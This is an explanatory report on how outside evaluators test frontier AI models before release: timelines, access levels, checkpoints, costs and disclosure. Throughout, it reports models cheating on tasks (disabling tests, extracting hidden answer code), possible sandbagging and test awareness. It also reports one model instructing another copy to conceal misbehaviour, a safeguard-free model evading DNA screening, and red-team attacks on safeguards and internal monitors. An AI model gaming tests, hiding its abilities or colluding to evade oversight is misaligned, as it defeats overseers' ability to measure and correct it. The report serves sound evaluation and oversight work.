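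Debugging continues throughout the run. Evaluators read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to learn why it passed or failed. The model may have misread the instructions, refused without saying so, or noticed that it was being tested. It may also have cheated, and the Network's examples of this include looking up answers online, disabling failing tests and finding solution files left in the test environment.

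Reading the transcripts before reporting a result can change it substantially. METR ran an automated monitor over 385 attempts by Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and people who read those transcripts confirmed 14. Counting these 14 attempts, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to around 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found faults in seven tasks, and removing them raised its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion about risk, but METR would have given a developer a different number before reading the transcripts.

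Evaluators can interpret a model's failures better if they can see its reasoning as well as its actions. A model may give a wrong answer because it can't do the task or because it is deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. The reasoning sometimes shows which it is, but finding no sign of sandbagging there proves little. METR examined only 81 Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning and called its evidence against sandbagging weak.

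### From preliminary findings to publication

The evaluator reports preliminary findings so that the developer can correct mistakes and act before release. The developer can only do this if it leaves enough time between the report and the release and has staff ready to respond. Some findings involve national security, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose those to developers.

Next, the developer checks the draft for sensitive content. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's Codex-Max report. METR considers it reasonable for a company to protect its technical secrets, and it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for those and would not decide METR's conclusions about safety. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public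 information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Evaluators could protect themselves by writing the informal understanding into the contract.

Confidential access does not always prevent criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR used non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument. The review concerned a different company and a document that was already public, so it is limited evidence of what OpenAI would allow before a launch.

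Evaluators themselves have reasons to withhold some material when they publish. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of its advice, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, dates METR's first checkpoint to 10 July and its preliminary results to 1 August. That compilation relies on research by an AI model with human spot-checks, but Sato, a METR staff member, confirms that METR shared an interim report on 1 August. By these dates, METR's first checkpoint came four weeks before the release, and its work took three of those weeks, which left OpenAI six days between the interim report and the release.

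METR asked whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR ran its software tasks on gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning version, and estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's system card, METR also found at least seven tasks that the model never completed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limits to its ability. This made it less likely that the test had become too easy.

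METR then looked for signs that the model was hiding what it could do. An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of this behavior, known as sandbagging. Manual reading showed that the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test, which the monitor was not checking for, and in one case correctly identified the exact test environment. METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to do so undetected.

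That judgement depended partly on an "assurance checklist", a set of questions to OpenAI about matters METR could not observe. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. It gave METR all the key background information METR requested and access to the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

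The checklist makes outside testing more informative but less independent. When METR used a similar checklist for Codex-Max three months later, it said it had assumed OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them. A company can answer honestly and still be wrong, for instance if training has unintentionally encouraged a model to conceal something.

METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, with some margin for further development. The published report omitted the precise wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

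### More access and a weaker measurement in 2026

METR had better access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. The legal terms were much the same, and OpenAI could still block some conclusions.

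Even so, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
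| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | — |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was therefore using the developer's information partly in place of its own measurement, where before it had used that information to support the measurement.

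In one of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, but said that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. To find out whether this has happened, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, so testing a model shortly before release is not enough. METR has begun to seek such access. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

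### Why these steps do not match the developer's stages

A developer first tests a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. An outside evaluator divides its testing into tasks, and it has to finish most of them before it can assess either one. A developer may need only days to compare a new model with an older one, because its staff already have the model, the harness and earlier results. An outside evaluator may spend those days getting its harness to work. If the developer then asks whether the model has crossed a threshold, the evaluator may not yet know whether a low score means a weak model or a broken test.

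The evaluator can give a provisional answer, as METR did for Codex-Max, or decline to give one, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, so it provided no formal assessment. Preregistration helps little when a model raises a question nobody prepared for. Declining is more honest than giving a hurried verdict, but the developer still has to decide without the evidence.

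Tests of safeguards can also finish too late for their stage. The testing group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's defences and found several partial weaknesses, but no complete jailbreak that produced high-quality answers. OpenAI was already acting on some of the findings and planned to strengthen the system after deployment. This may have been reasonable given how limited the weaknesses were, but it meant that part of the second stage took place after release.

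Even quick testing before release comes too late for some risks. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model, because those risks also arise from internal use and theft. It therefore recommended assessing them before or during training, with a margin for further development.

METR tried to provide such a margin with Codex-Max. It projected the growth in time horizons six months ahead, allowed for OpenAI having had similar models internally 60 days earlier, and took a value near the top of the resulting range as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering. Such a forecast can inform a developer before the next model exists, but it fails if progress suddenly accelerates, and someone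 has to check it against later models. Sol arrived soon after the six months ended. METR's standard estimate for Sol was below 20 hours, but the estimate that excluded cheating attempts was far above 20 hours, so the measurements could not show whether the forecast had held.

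## Which version of the model is tested

METR's forecast applied a result from one model to later ones. Most outside evaluations require a smaller extrapolation of the same kind, because evaluators typically test development checkpoints, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Customers get a later version, often with safeguards that the tested one lacked. How far the results apply to the released model depends on when in training the developer took the checkpoint and which safeguards the developer left on for testing.

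### What each version can show

Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to act on the results, for instance by changing the remaining training or tightening security. A dangerous ability found in the checkpoint will probably be present in the finished model, but later training may also add dangerous abilities that the checkpoint lacked. Testing a near-final checkpoint gives better evidence of which dangerous abilities the finished model will have, but leaves the developer less time to respond.

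The released system is the model plus its filters, monitors, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Evaluators need this version to learn how the product behaves in use, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that query caps may also leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

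Capability tests require removing both the model's refusals and its filters. Filters are easier to remove because they are separate programs, which the developer can switch off for an evaluator. Refusals are part of the model itself, so removing them means making another version, called "helpful-only" or "railfree". Tests of resistance to misuse need every safeguard in place, at the strength customers will get.

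A railfree version is a poor choice for studying behaviour, because removing refusals can also change a model's other behaviour, as Apollo Research's results for GPT-5 suggest. Ideally, evaluators would study the finished model in ordinary use, but before release they can only approximate this. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and the older GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and graded these answers automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break OpenAI's harassment policy. The figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the product, where other safeguards also operate. OpenAI calls the method experimental, because the estimates it produced for GPT-5.4 differed from that model's behaviour in real use.

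### What evaluators received

AISI and Apollo Research both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what they received as "late pre-deployment snapshots", but the evaluators' statements reprinted in the card describe it, in square brackets, as "an early snapshot". Both descriptions can be correct, since a checkpoint from late in training is still earlier than the released model, but neither specifies how much training followed.

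AISI got its snapshot a week before release. In AISI's artificial scenarios, the snapshot's output included unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The snapshot also acted to preserve its current state about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo found less deception in the snapshot it tested than in comparison models, but could not rule out that the snapshot behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic then compared the snapshots with the final version, found no significant differences on the dimensions it or the evaluators had studied, and expected the outside findings to be reasonably representative. Anthropic used its own assessments for this comparison, so outsiders had to trust its conclusion.

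SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the model could still refuse. SecureBio's biologists questioned both checkpoints by hand, but the benchmark scores came only from the newer one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, the newer checkpoint answered every question and scored 52%, more than any model SecureBio had tested before. It refused much more often when SecureBio asked it to work through protein-design tasks as an agent, which left too few complete attempts for firm conclusions. In some of these refusals, the model declined and then gave part of the answer anyway.

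SecureBio could not judge the safeguards either. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but the comparison was unfair because filters contributed to GPT-5.4's score. The checkpoint was tested without filters but still had its learned refusals, so SecureBio could not see everything the model could do or measure the protection customers would get.

SecureBio later had a better arrangement for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on the model OpenAI gave to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. It had access to several checkpoints, but reported results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a railfree version of that checkpoint. In one task, SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that sell DNA. The launch candidate refused. The railfree version evaded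 one commercial screening system on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the launch candidate would have shown that the model refused the task, but not that it could do it.

SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90%. The delay mattered less than it would have after a general release, because only trusted organisations had access, but the result came too late to affect the decision to give them the model.

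Other testers have examined several versions of a model. According to miclchen, the GPT-5 system card reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks attacking multiple checkpoints of the main reasoning model. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its team was not fully independent. For the earlier GPT-4o, red-teamers tested snapshots with different amounts of safety training from March to June 2024, continuing after OpenAI released the model in May. Testing several versions lets testers check whether a fix works and whether later training brings back an old weakness. Readers can use the results only if the testers record which version produced each one.

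### From the tested checkpoint to the released model

A test result applies to the released model if whatever produced it stays the same. For a capability result, this includes the model's parameters, its tools and harness, and how much computing it may use on each answer. A result about safeguards also depends on the refusal training, the system prompt, the filters and the thresholds at which they block a request. For a result about behaviour, the test situations must also be similar to those in real use, since models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Anthropic had some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently, because its behaviour on most of the dimensions studied did not differ significantly between late training, evaluation and pilot use inside and outside the company.

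The tested model almost always differs in some way from the released one, so the developer has to argue that the difference does not matter. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel on each answer. OpenAI generally treats the GPT-5.5 results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could affect the risk. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further for work in the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* omits results from outside biology because OpenAI considers the model's abilities there comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and gave it the same safety training.

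Both decisions save work and are reasonable if the developer knows which abilities a change affects. But training aimed at one skill can have side effects on others, and the developer will not find these if it retests only where it expects a difference. Repeating a small sample of the old tests in every area would check for them with little extra work.

The tests a developer needs to repeat depend on what changed. Further training can affect capability, refusals and behaviour, so all three need some retesting. New tools or a better harness can raise capability without any training, and can also give a model new ways to misbehave. A new filter threshold affects the safeguards but not capability results measured without safeguards. Safeguards need retesting most often because developers keep repairing them. During the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI committed to reproducing each reported jailbreak,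 fixing the weakness and testing again. It continued to test the safeguards during deployment.

Further training can make a safeguards result out of date while a capability result still holds. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 4% of dangerous requests get past its safeguards. An outside evaluator sends 1,000 such requests to a near-final checkpoint, and 20 (2%) get through. A version of the checkpoint without guardrails completes 80 of 200 dangerous tasks (40%). The developer then trains the model to refuse fewer harmless questions. Before release, it tests the old and new versions on 100 of the evaluator's requests. Two get past the old version's safeguards and six get past the new version's, which puts the new version over the 4% limit.

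With so few requests, a difference of four could easily be due to chance, so the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But six out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so the new version may well be over the limit. A finding of "no significant difference", such as Anthropic's for Sonnet 4.5, is therefore stronger evidence when it rests on a larger comparison. To find out whether the new version is over the limit, the developer has to run all 1,000 requests again. If 60 get through, the rate is about 6%, and the model fails a test that its checkpoint passed. If a version of the new model without guardrails still completes about 40% of the dangerous tasks, the capability result stands, and the developer only has to redo the mitigation assessment.

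### Three levels of access

Evaluators have no agreed way to describe what a developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues propose one that separates access to the model, information about it and time to work on it. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and gradients (measures of how small changes inside the network would affect its output). Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, each including everything in the previous one.

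| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, responses of the filters | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, statements about internal results, how the safeguards work | Tool and answer settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
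| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code names three standards that could count as appropriate but does not explain what each requires. They believe their levels match the three standards, and they treat AL1 as the minimum for frontier models. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting the first or second standard may not be enough to comply.

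The Code requires developers to give outsiders the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning, for monitoring after release. The paper infers that the same should apply before release, because the security risks and costs are probably similar. A developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret than one already on sale.

The levels also differ less in time than their descriptions suggest. All three give evaluators at least 20 business days, the period the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The authors describe evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but they argue elsewhere that a period of this length allows both. The outside evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, less than even AL1 requires.

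The case for deeper access is that it makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model does not have. With word probabilities, an evaluator can reach a precise estimate from fewer runs. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in models whose parameters are public, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator was known to have tried them on a closed model. The paper describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach.

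### Security, secrecy and a changing model

Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Hurel and colleagues examine these objections in detail. They wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper identifies seven security risks:

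- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- theft of an evaluator's login details;
- access that stays open after the work ends.

The paper rates these risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. It finds some risk even in black-box access, because someone could train a copy of a model on its answers. It treats write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the most dangerous kind. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and expert judgement. The paper calls them indicative and describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Few of its examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model then appeared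 on a public file-sharing network. This shows that handing over a model's parameters is risky, but evaluators can do most of the work in AL1 and AL2 while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

This is also Charnock and colleagues' main reply, though they accept that the dangers are real. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. They recommend giving access through an interface that does not expose the parameters, along with non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work on the developer's premises. Hurel and colleagues propose similar controls, as well as session logs and security checks on staff. Another objection is that these measures take up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that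 standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the burden.

The two papers classify fine-tuning differently. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues count it as write access, because someone who can alter a model may plant hidden behaviour in it or remove its safeguards. The risk depends largely on which copy the evaluator alters. Changes to a separate copy that the developer later deletes never reach customers, but the evaluator can query a more dangerous model until then.

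Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 but define the levels differently. They place a model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the reasoning under Hurel and colleagues' definition but not under Charnock and colleagues'. Hurel and colleagues also leave time out of the levels.

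The final version of a model often does not exist until shortly before launch, and better security does not resolve this objection. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the version under test no longer resembles the released one closely enough. Evaluators want both more time and the final version, but unless the developer delays the launch, starting earlier means testing an earlier version. If a developer stops changing a model five business days before launch, an evaluator that needs 20 days must spend the first 15 on earlier versions.

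The evaluator could do the slow work, such as fitting its harness and searching for weaknesses, on a near-final checkpoint. It could then use the last days to repeat the most important tests on the final version, with safeguards both on and off. This only works if the developer promptly tells the evaluator which checkpoint is final and what has changed since the last one, as OpenAI did when it warned METR about a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

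## How long outside tests run and who pays for them

An evaluator can repeat its main tests on the final version of a model only if it still has access and enough time left. Published figures for testing time are hard to compare because they measure different periods. Lead time runs from the evaluator's first access to the model's release. The access window covers the days when the evaluator can query the model, and it may close well before release. Working time covers the days the evaluator spends testing.

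### Counting the days

OpenAI and METR gave different figures for how long METR spent evaluating o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's system card put the work at 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks", according to miclchen. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. METR may also have included analysis time that OpenAI did not count. If the 15 days were working days, METR had three-quarters of the time that a standard of 20 business days would allow. If they were calendar days, it had about half.

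METR first had access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 calendar days before its release on 7 August. That is 20 business days, counting the first day but not the day of release. The preliminary results came on 1 August, after 16 business days, which left OpenAI four to read the results and act on them.

How long METR had access to GPT-5 is less certain, because public information does not settle whether it kept access until the release. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI said that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before deployment was more than two weeks and at most three. This suggests that METR's access ended at about the time it reported, although OpenAI may have counted access to each checkpoint separately.

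The number of days also doesn't show how many people did the testing. During SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand, or roughly one working day each. A larger team could have done more in that time, but only to a limited extent, because nobody can run the agent tests until someone has the harness working, and confidentiality rules may keep most of an evaluator's staff off the project.

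Lead time is normally counted up to the public release, which is too late for harms that can begin with internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment, while xAI said that those of Grok-4 finished before it.

### Disclosed periods in 2025 and 2026

The table lists periods that developers or evaluators have disclosed for particular models. The weekday figures are not adjusted for public holidays, and lead times exclude the day of release.

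| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed period | What it measures | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | Working time | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access window | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Working time | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to release | Lead time | 20 |
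| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to preliminary results on 1 August | Working time, at most | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | 22 September to release | Lead time | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November to preliminary report on 14 November | Working time, at most | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Working time | 6 |
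| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Access window | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Unclear | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Access window | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January to release | Lead time | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Access window | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | Access window | 4 |

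These figures vary in reliability. METR's and SecureBio's own reports give the dates for Codex-Max and GPT-5.5, and the Future of Life Institute also gives 22 September for AISI's access to Sonnet 4.5. NPR took the Astra figure from a disclosure by SecureBio. Most of the others come from miclchen, who quotes system cards and evaluators' reports but had an AI model do the research and only spot-checked it. The list is also incomplete, since many developers name an outside evaluator without disclosing how long it had to test.

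The time METR had with OpenAI's models grew for about a year, from six days with o1-preview in September 2024 to a week with GPT-4.5, at least 15 days with o3 and about three weeks with GPT-5. It then had ten days to produce preliminary findings on Codex-Max, but it could reuse much of its work on GPT-5, so the shorter period does not establish a decline. The disclosed periods for Anthropic's models have stayed at around a week or less, apart from Apollo's lead time. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects the problem to get worse.

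Two developers claim to have given outside evaluators much more time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind reported that its longest period of outside access was three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. Neither company named its evaluators, so readers can't check these claims against an evaluator's report. The survey asked for the longest period any evaluator received, so one unusually long evaluation could produce a high answer. For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute recorded outside testing as "not mentioned".

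SecureBio's public summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the dates when SecureBio had access to the model, so readers cannot tell whether it tested the safeguards only after the limited release because it ran out of time or because it had planned to.

### The norm of 20 business days

Two documents give 20 business days as a qualified benchmark. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits developers who sign the Code to give evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, but the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard.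 As quoted by miclchen, AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

Neither document therefore makes 20 days a fixed minimum. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" this much time for most evaluations, which is stronger than the Code's wording. A developer could argue that a minor update needs less, especially if the evaluator already has a working harness and results from the previous model. AISI's lightest tests were meant to take a few days. Separately, the Code allows a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator to go ahead without one if it searched early enough, and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

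Both documents list tasks for an evaluator to carry out, so the benchmark is best read as working time. By that measure, GPT-5's evaluation fell four days short, even though its lead time was exactly 20 business days. A developer that wants to meet the benchmark and leave itself a week to respond would have to give access about 25 business days before release, which is earlier than for any evaluation in the table.

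Astra is the clearest recent case of an outside evaluator getting too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got four, a fifth of the benchmark. Familiarity with earlier models is a weak justification here, since OpenAI had classified Astra's cyber capabilities at a level that none of its earlier models had reached, though a biology evaluator might still have been able to reuse most of its tests. OpenAI was also still interpreting its own results after the launch. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the alignment section on 9 September, six days after publication, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

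Charnock and colleagues judge that in one to three weeks evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually cannot design new methods, build special software for the model or repeat failed runs. With more time they can do all of these, which makes them more likely to find a hidden ability. The comparison assumes the same number of staff in both cases. It is based on argument and on evaluators' own accounts, since nobody has given matched teams one week and four weeks with the same model and compared what they found.

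### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, 12 days before the release, and eight of those days were weekdays. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than this for testing. The system card does not give the length of Apollo's access.

Good behaviour in Apollo's tests for deception is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from Apollo's later evaluation of GPT-5.5. Apollo put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it gave little sign of deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that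 it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in versions of the task without that pressure. An evaluator would need further experiments to find out whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour.

Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 would take a significant amount of time, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 at this stage", according to the system card. Apollo neither cleared the model nor reported that it was dangerous. A reader who sees only that Apollo tested Opus 4.6 before release could easily mistake the testing for an endorsement.

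Apollo had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier, under a week, but still reported results, with a warning about test awareness. The number of days alone therefore does not explain the different outcomes. An evaluator can run existing tests in a few days and attach a warning to the results, but if it thinks the results would be too unreliable to use even with a warning, it needs new tests. Short access thus favours questions for which tests already exist. AISI also tested Opus 4.6 in three working days, and CAISI in one week, but their work could not replace the assessment that Apollo thought it could not complete in the time it had.

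If Apollo had been given the benchmark 20 business days, counted from the arrival of the second checkpoint on Monday, 26 January, its testing would have ended on Friday, 20 February. Anthropic could then have released the model on 23 February at the earliest, 18 days later than it did. Even this might not have been enough time, since Apollo gave no estimate of how long it needed. Anthropic could have avoided some of the delay by giving Apollo an earlier checkpoint on which to develop the experiments. It could also have released the model on schedule and let Apollo finish afterwards, but then the findings could not have informed the release decision.

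SecureBio also had only short access to Astra, but it narrowed its assessment and disclosed how much time it had received. OpenAI therefore had some evidence from SecureBio before the launch, whereas Anthropic got none from Apollo, which refused. The choice between narrowing a test and refusing it probably depends on the subject. A biology benchmark still provides some information when half of its tasks are left out, but a shortened experiment on deception may not separate an honest model from one that is aware of the test.

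### What the money buys

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer, has the most direct effect on a test's result. OpenAI cites an AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack in many steps. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the larger budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have reported weaker performance.

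The cost rises quickly because evaluators repeat each task. If a million tokens cost $5 and an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 200 attempts cost $10,000 when each uses 10 million tokens and $100,000 when each uses 100 million. An evaluator with little money will prefer the smaller token budget, but a real attacker may not face the same limit. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 at $500 per attempt, a success costs $10,000 on average. A criminal group might consider that cheap, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring.

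Developers pay for much of the computing power used in outside tests. METR disclosed that it can use AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and the EU Code commits signatories to provide enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators that rely on a developer for computing power are also subject to its limits. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators got higher quotas than customers but still faced caps, such as limits on requests per minute or tokens per day. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported no such limits. Under a daily cap, using ten times as many tokens can take far more days, so a short access period also limits how intensively an evaluator can test the model.

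Staff time can change a result as much as computing power does. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 hours after human reviewers ruled out attempts in which the model cheated. An evaluator without the staff for that review would have published a figure more than twice as high.

Few people can do this work. The EU Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. SecureBio's three biologists had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. Funding for evaluators varies. METR accepts no fee from the companies, so it has to fund salaries from other sources. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. According to its published principles for assessments, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money for other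 assessments.

Evaluators and developers both pay for security. Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have appropriate security procedures to qualify, so it has to pay for secure systems and staff training before it can expect any work. The developer pays if it wants evaluators to work on its premises, where Charnock and colleagues suggest document rooms, escorts and background checks for the most sensitive material. This favours large, established evaluators, because a university group may have the right expertise but no money for the security a developer expects.

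The developer also supplies staff who set up access, explain the model's settings and investigate odd results. The Code lists engineering support among the resources evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may not have people with the right experience, or may need them for other work. Shorter evaluations take less staff time, which gives a company a reason to prefer them even when the launch date is flexible.

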